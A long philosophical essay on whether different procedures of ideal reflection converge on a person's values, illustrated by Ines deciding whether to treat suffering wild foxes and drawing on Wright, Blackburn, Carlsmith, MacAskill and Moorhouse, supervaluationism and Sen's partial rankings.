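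One commenter in the discussion of Wei Dai's post asked whether a series of steps, each of which seemed reasonable and cautious at the time, could lead to several stable outcomes. The commenter would be astonished if there were only one, since fashion and upbringing shape people's opinions along the way. Every stable outcome would also look acceptable to the people living in it, because if they objected to it, they would still be changing it. The commenter's example is a future in which everyone has an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre and is content. To show that these people have gone wrong, the commenter suggests asking whether they could still survive as hunter-gatherers. This is an odd test of value, but the commenter has to bring in a test from outside that society because the contented people would not apply this one themselves.

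Another commenter described Wei Dai's examples as cases of "being stupid". Agents usually have a reason to stop being stupid, but doing so need not move their underlying values towards anything. If they can also change their own preferences, they may cycle or behave chaotically. A more hopeful participant thought that all the faults on Wei Dai's list could be checked against reality, and that contact with reality would draw people into the basin. This seems plausible for an ideology that rests on false history, but it is hard to see what Ines could check to find out how much wildness matters.

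The source of the attractor's content is also unclear. If the values a person converges on are more complex than her current ones, something must supply the extra detail. If they are simpler because she has removed contradictions, the pull towards them may just be the preference for simplicity that subjectivists find hard to justify.

Gloor knows of no way to identify a person's true values except as those that lie in a broad basin when she reflects in the way she would most endorse. On this account, the basin determines which values are her true ones, rather than surrounding true values that already exist. This suits a subjectivist better than Wei Dai's original question does, but it makes convergence a condition for having true values and gives no reason to expect convergence.

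### Judgments that survive every improvement

Reflection may have no last stage at which Ines could find the answer. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright described a property that does not require one. A claim is *superassertible* if someone can have a warrant for it (good enough grounds to assert it) that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. Wright thought this property could serve as truth in areas where our best standards can reach every truth, which may include comedy and ethics. If "Ines should start the programme" is superassertible, there is some stage N at which she has a warrant for it, and she keeps that warrant however she continues from there. Superassertibility is more demanding than settling because it covers every way of continuing after N, while settling concerns only one run of reflection.

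Simon Blackburn reached a similar idea through expressivism, the view that moral judgments express desire-like attitudes rather than describe moral facts. If Ines's judgment about the programme only expresses an attitude, it is hard to see what she could mean by saying she might be wrong. Blackburn answered in 1998 that she admires qualities such as information, imagination, maturity and coherence, and knows that people who lack them form bad opinions. She can suppose that she lacks them too, and that some improvement would overturn her judgment. She can't step outside her attitudes to check, but she can examine some of them while relying on others, like sailors who repair their boat at sea.

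Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, develops this suggestion into an exact theory. One outlook is *accessible* from another if a person can reach it through a series of changes, each an improvement by the standards she holds at the time. Her present outlook and all those accessible from it make up her *improvement set*. An outlook is a *stable point* for a judgment if it and every outlook accessible from it contain that judgment. An improvement set *favours* a judgment if each outlook in it either is a stable point for that judgment or can still lead to one. In the first version of the theory, it is determinately correct for someone to believe *p* if and only if her own improvement set favours *p*.

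Suppose Ines's improvements could lead equally well to a stable point for starting the programme or to one for leaving the valley alone. Her set would then favour neither judgment. Gamester says she might as well flip a coin on such a question, and concludes that it has no determinate answer. Her different routes of improvement are much like different procedures, so for Gamester a moral question has a determinate answer only if those routes do not end in conflicting stable points.

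Favouring is still weaker than convergence. After watching the fox cubs, Ines might judge that she ought to listen more to the ecologists, and after listening to them, that she ought to go back to the cubs. If each outlook looks better from the other, she could alternate between them for ever, even though a stable point was always within reach.

Andy Egan's objection (2007) is about fundamental errors, which are mistaken judgments that no improvement would lead a person to give up. Suppose Ines's judgment that suffering outweighs wildness is stable in this way, and so is her neighbour's opposite judgment. On Blackburn's account, Ines is mistaken only if some improvement would change her mind, so she can be sure that none of her stable judgments is mistaken. But she must think her neighbour's stable judgment is mistaken, because she disagrees with it. She can therefore conclude, without examining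 anyone's reasons, that other people can make fundamental errors and she can't. Her neighbour can reason the same way about her. Blackburn had said it would be "unpardonably smug" for someone to think herself free of other people's defects, and Egan used the phrase against Blackburn's own theory.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that he had explained only what it is to *worry* about being in moral error, not what moral error is. Gamester agrees with Sebastian Köhler that the objection still arises. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, argues instead that someone who says she might be mistaken is expressing moral uncertainty. Ines could then doubt a judgment without supposing that any improvement would overturn it. This may be a better account of what she means, but it removes the link between error and where reflection leads, which a defender of convergence needs.

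In his own reply, Gamester gives up the special place that his first version gave the believer's outlook. When two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, he takes the question between them to be indeterminate. He compares this to vagueness. A tap on the shoulder is permissible and a punch is not, but for some amounts of force in between, no further inquiry could settle whether they are permissible. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, likewise explains normative indeterminacy as resistance to inquiry. If Ines and her neighbour are both reasonable, neither has the determinately correct view, and neither is safe from an error that threatens the other. Gamester also says that an expressivist can make sense of the possibility that a judgment survives every improvement and is still wrong, by supposing that expressivism itself is false.

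This answers the charge of smugness, but it has a drawback. A lasting disagreement no longer shows that someone has made a mistake, but that the disputed question has no answer. Much also depends on which outlooks count as reasonable. If a well-informed and coherent dalek has a reasonable outlook, then it is indeterminate whether extermination is wrong. To exclude the dalek, Gamester would need to find a fault in its outlook other than having the wrong values, and Smith spent many years looking for such a fault.

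### Which differences self-correction removes

Shared corrections work best when the procedures' results differ only about means. Reflecting alone, Ines might reject the programme because she assumes it would need roads and fences, while the assembly might accept it because one delegate knows that a vet could treat the animals on foot. Both want the valley to stay wild, so they would agree once Ines learned this. More time can also help if Ines overlooked a cheaper treatment in her haste.

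Removing incoherence can also change what a person wants for its own sake, as it did for Hubin's two people who could find no relevant difference between friends and strangers. But Ines can make her aims fit together in more than one way. In solitary reflection, she might decide that wildness matters only because it is usually good for animals. The assembly might decide that humans should not relieve suffering they did not cause. Both would have corrected the same incoherence, but their conclusions would be further apart than before.

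The effect of self-correction depends on what people regard as a fault. After years alone, Ines may come to think that sympathy for the other delegates would distort her judgment, and so discount it. The other delegates may think that solitude makes people stubborn, and discount whatever Ines became attached to while she was alone. Each side improves its procedure by its own standards, but the changes make the procedures diverge.

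The procedures would converge if each treated disagreement with the other as a sign of error. A realist has good reason to do this, since two thermometers that give different readings of the same room cannot both be right. If there is no independent truth, disagreement alone does not show that either procedure is faulty. Ines may still discover that her verdict depended on something she considers irrelevant, such as which book she read first. This gives her a reason to be less confident in both verdicts, but not a replacement for them.

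Only the shared starting point bears directly on ultimate aims, and it prevents differences rather than removing them. Every procedure begins with Ines's distress at the starving cubs, so it would be surprising if one of them led her to want cubs to starve. Researchers can use simulations of reflection to explore how far initial differences persist. Ines's wish to relieve suffering conflicts with her wish to leave nature wild before any procedure begins, so every procedure starts with that conflict.

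## The view that reflection ends in different places and the agent must choose

Ines could resolve that conflict in favour of the animals or of wild nature, and the outcome may depend on accidents of her reflection. Some philosophers expect such cases to be common. A few conclude that no hypothetical version of Ines can settle the matter for her, and that she must choose which of her possible selves to follow.

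### How the route can change the result

Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists but contains no falsehoods, so a reader can't undo its effect by checking facts. Both outlooks could last, and a person holding either one would see nothing wrong with how they came to it.

In another of Carlsmith's cases, people who use a machine that produces bliss regularly come to regard time in it as the highest good, because it rewards the brain so strongly. Travel, good food and love also reward the brain, and the machine does not differ from them in kind, so it is hard to dismiss the change as addiction. Suppose someone now puts other things ahead of pleasure and learns that a spell in the machine would change her mind. Whether her idealized self prizes the machine depends on whether idealizing her includes that spell, and her present values don't obviously determine whether it should.

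One way to separate brainwashing from honest persuasion is to ask whether the same method could have convinced the person of anything. If a fiery speaker could talk Ines into any view, it means little that he talked her into this one. But people become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and nobody calls that brainwashing. The novel passes the test because it works only through its particular content. A realist could still defend the test because a method that can instil any belief is a poor guide to the truth, but a subjectivist can't use that defence.

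Requiring Ines to learn everything eventually does not help, since the order may still matter. Suppose she starts at *w* = 0.5. Watching the fox cubs moves her weight halfway to 1, and reading the ecologists moves it halfway to 0. If she watches the cubs first, she goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375, and she leaves the valley alone. If she reads first, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625, and she starts the programme. The order need not affect what she believes about the facts. If she follows the rules of probability in estimating how many cubs survive, the two reports will lead her to the same estimate in either order. But watching the cubs also changes what she cares about, and no rule requires changes of that kind to have the same result in either order.

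Carlsmith thinks ordinary lives are full of such accidents. Someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, so he moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Carlsmith says only that the influence of such accidents *may* persist under better conditions. A defender of convergence can reply that longer reflection would let Ines revisit the cubs and the ecologists many times, so her first encounter would matter less and less. That is true in the arithmetic above, but if she keeps alternating, her weight approaches 2/3 after each visit to the cubs and 1/3 after each return to the ecologists, so her most recent encounter matters instead.

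### No single standpoint for comparing lives

The defender might also say that order stops mattering once Ines has fully absorbed everything, because her fully informed selves would then know the same things and could compare every life open to her. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that nobody could be in that position. The full information accounts she criticizes, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, hold that what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully comprehended, both imaginatively and intellectually, her situation and the ways her life might go.

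Rosati's examples include the choice between a religious life and a secular one, and between a life in the arts and a life in business. Each option would make the chooser a different person, with different loves and pains. To comprehend the religious life imaginatively, she would have to know what prayer is like for a believer, not just that it consoles believers, and that seems to require believing. Some satisfactions of a secular life seem to require not believing, and nobody can have both outlooks at once. She could live one life after the other, but she would then remember both as the person she had become by the end. A convert may remember her years without faith quite differently from how they felt at the time.

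Ines might become a ranger. After thirty years of letting animals die, she may have a calm that lets her see what is good about wild land. Or she might become a vet, and after thirty years of treating animals, the ranger's calm may look to her like callousness. Rosati's argument removes one reason for expecting the ranger and the vet to agree about the valley, though it doesn't show that they would disagree. An assembly could include both versions of Ines and avoid the need for a single standpoint, but it would have to adopt a voting rule, and that rule might decide the outcome.

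Rosati also denies that a fully informed self would have authority over the actual person. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports Rosati's objection that full information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Someone may have a personal ideal that conflicts with those motives, as when a timid man wants to be brave. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are themselves part of a person's motivation. A full information account can then include them, but this doesn't help a person who has two ideals and can live up to only one.

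### What the starting content decides

Sharon Street reached a related conclusion by asking what valuing involves. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she proposed that something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Valuing has some rules of its own. A man who claims to value his health but sees no reason to do anything it requires doesn't really value it. Such rules govern how people pursue their ends but don't supply the ends. Even after perfect scrutiny, then, what people have reason to do depends on the values they started with, which come from evolution, upbringing and chance.

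Street accepts some odd consequences of her view. Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought him plainly irrational. In 2009 Street argued that if the man is really coherent, and we imagine him in detail, we should conclude that his reasons differ from ours. She calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics".

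This argument is about different people and does not by itself show that one person's procedures will diverge. It even leaves room for much agreement among humans, who share much of their evolutionary history. If nearly all of Ines's other judgments counted against her love of wildness, she would probably reject it under any careful scrutiny. But her judgments are divided, so the result may depend on where she starts. If she first examines her love of wildness in light of everything else, including her concern for suffering, she may give it up. If she first examines her concern for suffering, her love of wildness still counts in the assessment.

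### Too many ideal selves

A 2022 article in *Synthese* uses the example of a woman called Greenie to argue that one person can have many ideal selves. Greenie wants health, happiness and good relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She could live well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She could also become an eco-terrorist and find happiness and purpose among her comrades. An objectivist can rule out that life because there are reasons not to kill people, whatever Greenie wants. For a subjectivist, it may be another coherent way of working out her desires.

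Idealization removes options when it corrects mistakes, but it also adds them. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit may have a reason to try one because she would love it. Once everything Greenie *would* want counts, she has far more lives to choose from than before. Perhaps a single ideal self can survey them all, but she may find several equally attractive and have no way to choose between them. Or perhaps no single self can, as Rosati argued, and Greenie has many ideal selves who disagree. For example, the terrorist would horrify the conservationist and despise her comfortable life.

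The article argues against Greenie favouring the ideal self most like her now, partly because likeness can be measured in several ways. One self might keep more of her present values, while another keeps the ones she holds most strongly or has held longest. More importantly, idealizing was meant to correct mistakes in her present outlook, so closeness to that outlook is a strange reason to favour a self. Her ideal selves could vote instead, and the article suggests that some voting method would probably produce a winner, but Greenie could never carry out the calculation. The selves in the majority might also support the same act for incompatible reasons, and it is hard to see why their verdict should move her.

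The article's own remedy is modelled on trusteeship. Greenie should do what a particular ideal self would want her to do, namely the one that the actual Greenie, with all her limitations, would choose to be if she could see them all. That self then acts like a trustee, who uses her own judgment about the beneficiary's interests instead of simply taking instructions. Leaving the choice to the muddled person whose faults made idealization necessary may seem perverse, but the article replies that her choice cannot bring those faults back, because every candidate is already informed and coherent. This is a reasonable answer, but the article admits that the original problem remains if she wouldn't make a definite choice. Ines, for example, trusts solitary thought on some days and distrusts it on others, so she might well choose the ranger on Monday and the vet on Tuesday.

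### Divergence under good conditions

Two recent works ask whether different people would converge if they had plenty of time and help. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's warning that an artificial intelligence with almost the right values could still produce a worthless future. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary cases because people developed both to fit the same intuitions, such as that giving to charity is good and robbing the poor is bad, but this is no reason to expect them to agree about extreme cases. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian wants only to reduce suffering. They may support the same charities, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty.

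Yudkowsky also argued that reality corrects false beliefs but not ultimate aims. A mind that removes its own inconsistencies could therefore end up with any of many coherent sets of aims. Carlsmith asks why this should hold for machines and not for people, who also have tangled motives and sort them out in ways that depend on accidents. If the argument is sound, ethical reflection is "substantially a free for all". People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but he says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge. He calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

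Carlsmith objects that an argument is missing, but he does not claim to have proved the opposite. He thinks the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's picture are questionable in many ways. He also expects that a great many people, if they could arrange the whole universe, would do far better than a paperclip maximizer.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives more specific reasons for doubt. It defines *WAM-convergence* as convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational. This happens if, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power come to accurately understand what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. They must want to promote the good *de dicto*, meaning that they want to do whatever is best and would change course if they learned that something else was best. Someone who would keep fighting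 poverty even after learning that something else was better does not qualify. Conditions are "reasonably good" if there are no major obstacles to producing a mostly great future once most people are motivated to do so. An early event that permanently closed off such a future would be a major obstacle.

People already agree about a lot, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is weak evidence that their views would converge on reflection. Almost everyone values health and wealth, in part because they are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of both, those who identify well-being with pleasure will favour very different lives from those who identify it with getting what one wants. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against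 it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Past moral progress does not reassure them much either. The spread of liberal values may have been a single wave in which other values could easily have spread instead, or an effect of industrial economies that would disappear along with them. People also judge progress by the values they ended up with, so they would probably see progress whatever those values were. And movements against slavery and discrimination relied on people who could speak up for themselves. The Forethought essay points out that chickens cannot do this, and neither can Ines's foxes.

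MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have so far done very little moral reflection. They compare reflection to a partly random walk from a shared starting point. Two walkers who have each gone ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Because the walkers start together, the comparison fits two of Ines's own procedures as well as two people.

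How far apart two views drift during reflection depends on whether anything pulls them back. Suppose two views start together, and each year of reflection moves each of them one unit in an independent random direction. After *n* years, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between them is √(2*n*), which is about 14 units after a century and 141 after ten thousand years. Suppose instead that each year both views first move a tenth of the way back towards a common point, then take the random step. Their typical distance then never exceeds about 3.2 units, however long reflection continues. The comparison is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but it can't show that views will diverge, because defenders of self-correction believe in the kind of pull that the simple random walk omits.

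MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how advanced AI could pull people's views together. It could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, and could correct many factual and logical mistakes. They expect this to help, but argue that people who start from different values and trust different ways of reflecting might still move apart without making any factual or logical mistakes.

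MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a higher standard than Ines needs. They believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even small disagreements could lose a great deal of it. Ines only needs her procedures to agree about which side of 0.5 her weight falls on. MacAskill and Moorhouse also require accuracy, so they would count it as a failure if everyone converged on a mistaken view. But for an idealizing subjectivist, there is nothing beyond the idealized attitudes for people to be mistaken about.

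### Advisers without authority

Carlsmith (2021) considers what a person should do if her possible selves diverge. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. That world isn't conscious, and the being can only describe it as a little like happiness, and perhaps like abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create that world or a world of happy puppies, and the being tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he became this being, but he still has to decide whether to trust the process that would turn him into it.

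Even a perfectly informed person would have to make choices. Suppose Ines should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has full information. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in her present situation. When she asks what that is, she finds that she would try to do what she should. She can repeat these questions forever unless she simply decides. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Ruth Chang, Carlsmith calls it passive to treat every choice as an attempt to match an outside standard. He thinks people must also be active, and partly create the selves whose values they live by.

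Carlsmith therefore treats hypothetical selves as advisers. A person can choose how far to defer to them, and they have no authority over her unless she grants it. Even selves who diverge may agree on enough to be useful. Carlsmith extends this view to the case in which all procedures agree. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to be guided by such a self, even if every procedure led to it. The friend would still have to decide how to respond to the fact that he would become Voldemort under conditions he had thought ideal.

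A defender of convergence can object that a good procedure would already have taken the friend's horror into account. If the horror survived reflection, at least one sound procedure would have led him to reject Voldemort, and the procedures would not all have agreed. So the friend can reject the self they agree on only by relying on an attitude that he would lose by reflecting. It is unclear why that attitude should take priority, especially if it rests on a mistake like Alfred's about Doggo. Carlsmith need not say that it always should, since he denies that either the present attitude or the later one takes priority automatically.

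Carlsmith's conclusion removes much of the appeal of idealizing subjectivism. If Ines may reject a verdict on which every procedure agrees, that verdict can't be what makes things valuable for her. Carlsmith largely accepts this. The version of the view he favours holds only that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to various processes and imagined advisers. He has no full account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary, although he notes that it differs from picking between two identical items, because the chooser is not indifferent. He also describes such choices as in a sense infallible, though the word "correct" may at some point stop applying to them. One commenter found the description odd, since nobody calls their taste in food infallible.

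### The wager on convergence

Someone who doubts that procedures converge might still think it prudent to act as if they did, because deferring to the outcome of one could help and could not hurt. If the procedures agree, a person who relies on her present convictions may miss the answer they agree on. If they don't, all the possible outcomes have equal standing, so she loses nothing by deferring to one of them.

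Gloor described this wager in a reply to Carlsmith and argued that it works only for people whose values are still under-defined. Someone with firm convictions may have to give up something she thinks worth fighting for, in exchange for the somewhat arbitrary result of one procedure. He compared moral aims to athletic ones. A runner may devote herself to becoming an ideal marathon runner while knowing that sprinters have an equal claim to be called fit. If she discovered there was no single ideal of fitness, she would have no reason to let a coin toss turn her into a sprinter.

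Gloor also argues that the two possible losses are of the same kind. An answer on which all procedures agreed would matter to Ines because she would find it compelling after thinking as well as she could. If she already has a conviction of that sort, it matters to her in the same way, whether or not anyone else would come to share it. The table gives invented payoffs for two versions of Ines, one torn and one convinced, on the assumption that any answer the procedures agree on differs from what she would do now.

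| Illustration only | Procedures agree | Procedures disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Torn Ines defers | 10 | 4 |
| Torn Ines acts now | 4 | 4 |
| Convinced Ines defers | 10 | 4 |
| Convinced Ines acts now | 4 | 10 |

Let *p* be the probability that the procedures agree, *G* what Ines gains by deferring if they do, and *L* what she loses by deferring if they don't. Deferring has the higher expected payoff when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). For torn Ines, *L* is 0, so she should defer if there is any chance of agreement. For convinced Ines, *G* and *L* are both 6, so she should defer only if agreement is more likely than not. If *p* is 0.3, her expected payoff is 5.8 if she defers and 8.2 if she acts on her conviction.

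Gloor's reply defeats the claim that nobody has anything to lose, but it relies on Ines's conviction being a good one. Brainwashed people are convinced too, and so was Alfred. Gloor allows for this by assuming that Ines is not making an easily identifiable mistake. Ines also doesn't have to choose between deferring completely and not deferring at all. Gloor suggests that people use cautious procedures, which fill in their views where they are unsure and leave their firm convictions unchanged. Carlsmith found it plausible that confident people should prefer such procedures, and added that very uncertain people might reasonably prefer them too.

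The wager also leaves out the harm of waiting, since cubs will keep starving in the valley while Ines reflects. And the value of 10 for deferring when the procedures agree assumes that she would be glad of their shared verdict. If Carlsmith is right, she may reject it, as his friend could reject Voldemort.

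## The view that partial agreement among procedures is enough

The wager treats agreement as all or nothing, but Ines's procedures could agree about some of her options and disagree about others. An idealizing subjectivist may think this partial agreement is enough. On this view, Ines makes a mistake if she does something that every sound procedure would lead her to reject. Where the procedures disagree, there is no fact about what she should prefer, and she can accept that.

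People already tolerate indeterminacy in ordinary words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but many cases are clear. "Valuable for Ines" may be vague in the same way. Solitary reflection and debate may lead her to different views about how much to interfere with the valley, but it would be surprising if either led her to fill it with concrete. Doing so on a whim would be a mistake, even if there were no single right way to treat the valley.

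### Truth on every way of drawing the line

Supervaluationism is a theory of how sentences containing vague words can be true. It starts from all the admissible ways of making a word precise. For example, "bald" might mean having fewer than 10,000 hairs, or having fewer than 20,000. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on every admissible way, determinately false if false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. If those were the only two admissible ways, a man with 5,000 hairs would be determinately bald, and it would be indeterminate whether a man with 15,000 was. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) uses the standard term "supertrue" for a sentence that is true on every allowable interpretation.

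For Ines, the vague phrase is "what she would value after ideal reflection", and each candidate procedure is one way of making it precise. If she would reject the concrete under every procedure, then it is true that she would reject it after ideal reflection, whichever procedure the phrase refers to. This explains why agreement matters even if the procedures don't detect anything and their results aren't counted as votes.

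The theory has an odd consequence when every procedure strictly ranks two options but the procedures disagree about which is better. It is then determinately true that one option is better than the other, although there is no fact about which one. Supervaluationists likewise accept that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, although this is not true of any particular number. Critics think that keeping classical logic does not justify accepting such results. Ines can tolerate them more easily, since she only needs to know which options to rule out.

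### The rankings that all procedures share

The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar test to rankings. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), he considered measures of inequality that are all reasonable but sometimes conflict, and proposed relying on the comparisons they share. Suppose three people could divide 100 coins as 20, 30 and 50, as 15, 42 and 43, or as 10, 30 and 60. One measure of inequality is the poorest person's share, and another is the gap between the richest and the poorest. The last division is the most unequal by both measures. They rank the other two differently, because the first gives the poorest person more but has a slightly wider gap. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argued that people could likewise recognize slavery as a terrible injustice without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be.

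Suppose Ines has four options. She can send vets into the valley on foot (A), or let them drive in, which is cheaper and reaches more animals but scars the ground (B). She can also leave the valley alone (C) or sell it to a quarry (D). Her three procedures end with these rankings:

| Procedure | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary reflection | A | B | C | D |
| Debate | B | A | C | D |
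| Assembly | A | C | B | D |

All three procedures put D last and A above C. Debate puts B above A while the other two put A above B, so the comparison between A and B is unsettled. The comparison between B and C is also unsettled, because only the assembly puts C above B. Ines can rule out C and D because every procedure puts A above them. Sen calls an option *maximal* if no available option is better than it, so the maximal options here are A and B.

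This pairwise test can permit an option that no procedure ranks first. If one procedure ranked three options A, C, B and another ranked them B, C, A, neither A nor B would beat C on both, so C would be maximal. But "C is the best option" would be false on both procedures, and therefore determinately false. Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), allowed only options that come first on some permissible ranking, which would exclude C. That seems harsh if C is a decent compromise, and Sen's test at least lets Ines choose it.

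Procedures can also agree about many decisions while disagreeing widely about *w*. Suppose solitary reflection ends at 0.7, debate at 0.55 and the assembly at 0.3. A project relieves *r* units of suffering and removes *l* units of wildness. A procedure with weight *w* approves it when *wr* > (1 − *w*)*l*, or *r*/*l* > (1 − *w*)/*w*. The thresholds are about 0.43 for solitary reflection, 0.82 for debate and 2.33 for the assembly. All three would approve medicated bait that relieved three units of suffering for each unit of wildness lost, and reject a fence that relieved one unit for every three lost. They would disagree about a programme with a ratio of 1. A procedure that never settled would still give the same verdicts on the bait and the fence, provided that its weight stayed between 0.3 and 0.7.

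### How fragile the agreement is

In a fourth procedure, Ines reads the novel that turns altruists into egoists, and afterwards she cares only about money. The quarry would pay her, leaving the valley alone costs nothing, and vets who drive are cheaper than vets who walk, so she ranks the options D, C, B, A. This reverses every comparison on which the other three procedures agreed, so all four agree on none. In general, adding a procedure can only remove shared comparisons. Anyone who relies on partial agreement therefore needs a reason to exclude the fourth procedure, and so needs some account of which procedures belong in the candidate class.

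The boundary of that class may be vague. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the novel counts. Then it is indeterminate whether "A is better than C" is determinately true, since the sentence passes the test if the class excludes the novel and fails if the class includes it. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* notes that Timothy Williamson explained in 1994 how supervaluationists can accommodate this higher-order vagueness. They can describe a vague boundary consistently, but that won't restore Ines's shared ranking if the novel is a borderline member.

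Procedures can also agree on many pairs of options without helping someone choose. In the original example, the three procedures agree on four of the six pairs, but three of those four involve the quarry, which Ines may never have considered. Among the three options she takes seriously, they agree on only one pair. If she replaced the quarry with ten absurd options that every procedure ranked below A, B and C, the procedures would agree on 31 of 33 pairs, not counting comparisons among the absurd options, and she would be no closer to deciding about the vets. The case for partial agreement therefore depends on whether the procedures agree about the choices that people actually find hard. In Ines's case they agree about one such choice, since all three favour sending vets on foot over leaving the valley alone.

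### The temptation to take a vote

Two of Ines's three procedures rank A above B. Declaring A the winner on that basis would fill the gaps in the shared ranking and prevent a single strange procedure from blocking everything, but it requires a voting rule.

Suppose three of five procedures rank the three serious options A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Plurality voting counts only first places, so A wins 3 to 2. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. The two voting rules therefore produce different winners from the same rankings.

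The result also depends on which options Ines includes. If she drops C, which had no chance of winning, the Borda count gives A 3 points and B 2, so A wins instead. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent ranking while meeting three further conditions. The rule must rank one option above another whenever every individual ranking does, compare any two options only by how the individual rankings order those two, and not let one voter dictate the outcome. Sen's shared ranking meets these three conditions and is consistent, but it is incomplete.

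Another problem with counting procedures is that it isn't clear when two of them are distinct. Suppose the two procedures that favour B are debate and a jury of copies. If Ines counts a debate of a hundred years and a debate of two hundred years separately, and does the same with the jury, B has four first places to A's three, although nobody has learned anything new about the valley. Adding near-copies with the same rankings does not change the shared ranking, which is one of the best reasons for preferring it to a vote.

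A milder proposal treats a comparison as settled if *nearly* all procedures agree on it. With four options, requiring more than three quarters of the procedures to agree also prevents cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Each procedure can support at most three of those four steps, so at least one step must fall short of the required agreement. This would let Ines disregard one egoistic novel among twenty procedures. But she would still have to decide how to count the procedures, and someone who wanted the quarry could think up more novels.

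### Whether an imperfect candidate deserves the name

A ranking with gaps is less than people usually expect from a theory of value. David Lewis considered a different unmet expectation in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). People tend to think that genuine values would be values whatever anyone was disposed to care about. Lewis's theory does not quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but he admitted that it comes "too close for comfort". He concluded that, strictly speaking, nothing fully deserves to be called a value, but that, loosely speaking, the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions deserve it well enough. He thought the choice between speaking strictly and loosely was largely a matter of temperament.

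This fits Lewis's general way of analysing concepts. As Nolan explains in *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, a theory gives a word such as "pain" or "value" a role, and the word names whatever plays enough of that role and more of it than any rival. The theory may be wrong about some details. Lewis also held that no philosophical argument should make us give up the belief that values exist, which gave him a reason to accept an imperfect candidate. Nolan doubts that any interesting belief is immune to argument, but thinks common sense can still count heavily.

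Smith (1989) allowed for a similar fallback. He held that if there were no valid principles of reason behind moral judgments, every judgment that an act is right would, strictly speaking, be false. But people could then decide that rightness "isn't everything we thought it was", and perhaps make it relative to different people, rather than conclude that nothing is right.

The shared ranking is a fairly good, though imperfect, candidate for what is valuable for Ines. It comes from her own concerns, allows her to be mistaken, and guides some of her choices. But the ranking from each single procedure does all this and also settles every comparison, so it is hard to say that the shared ranking plays more of the role of value than any of these rankings does. The shared ranking's advantage is that choosing any one of the others would be arbitrary.

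Perhaps Ines should not treat the shared ranking as a rival. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* points out that people before Newton did not distinguish mass from weight, so they might have been using "heavier than" to refer to greater mass or to greater weight. When they said that an ox was heavier than a fox, they were right either way. But a rock on the Moon could have more mass than a rock on Earth and weigh less, and what they meant by the word did not determine which rock was heavier. "Valuable for Ines" could likewise refer indeterminately to the results of several procedures, and the shared ranking would list what is true on all of them.

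Lewis's concession does not by itself justify this extension. He gave up necessity, which a theory can do while still ranking every option. Disagreement between people is a different problem because it would leave gaps in the ranking. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes such nonconvergence as a recurring problem for theories that define values by our responses, because people may respond differently. Whether the name "value" still fits despite disagreement seems to be a matter of degree. Keeping the word would be reasonable if sound procedures disagreed only about driving and walking, but much less reasonable if they agreed only about concrete.

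### What to do when the verdict is indeterminate

Suppose Ines has ruled out C and D and must choose between A and B. She should not assume that they are equally good. If they were, any small improvement to A, such as a slightly better vet, would make it the better option. But debate might still favour B over the improved A, so the comparison would remain unsettled. John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness in "better than". Ruth Chang thinks the options may be "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equally good. Ines's delegates can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about driving. This is a conflict of value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes from the cases Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend discussed, in which people cannot express one theory in the terms of another.

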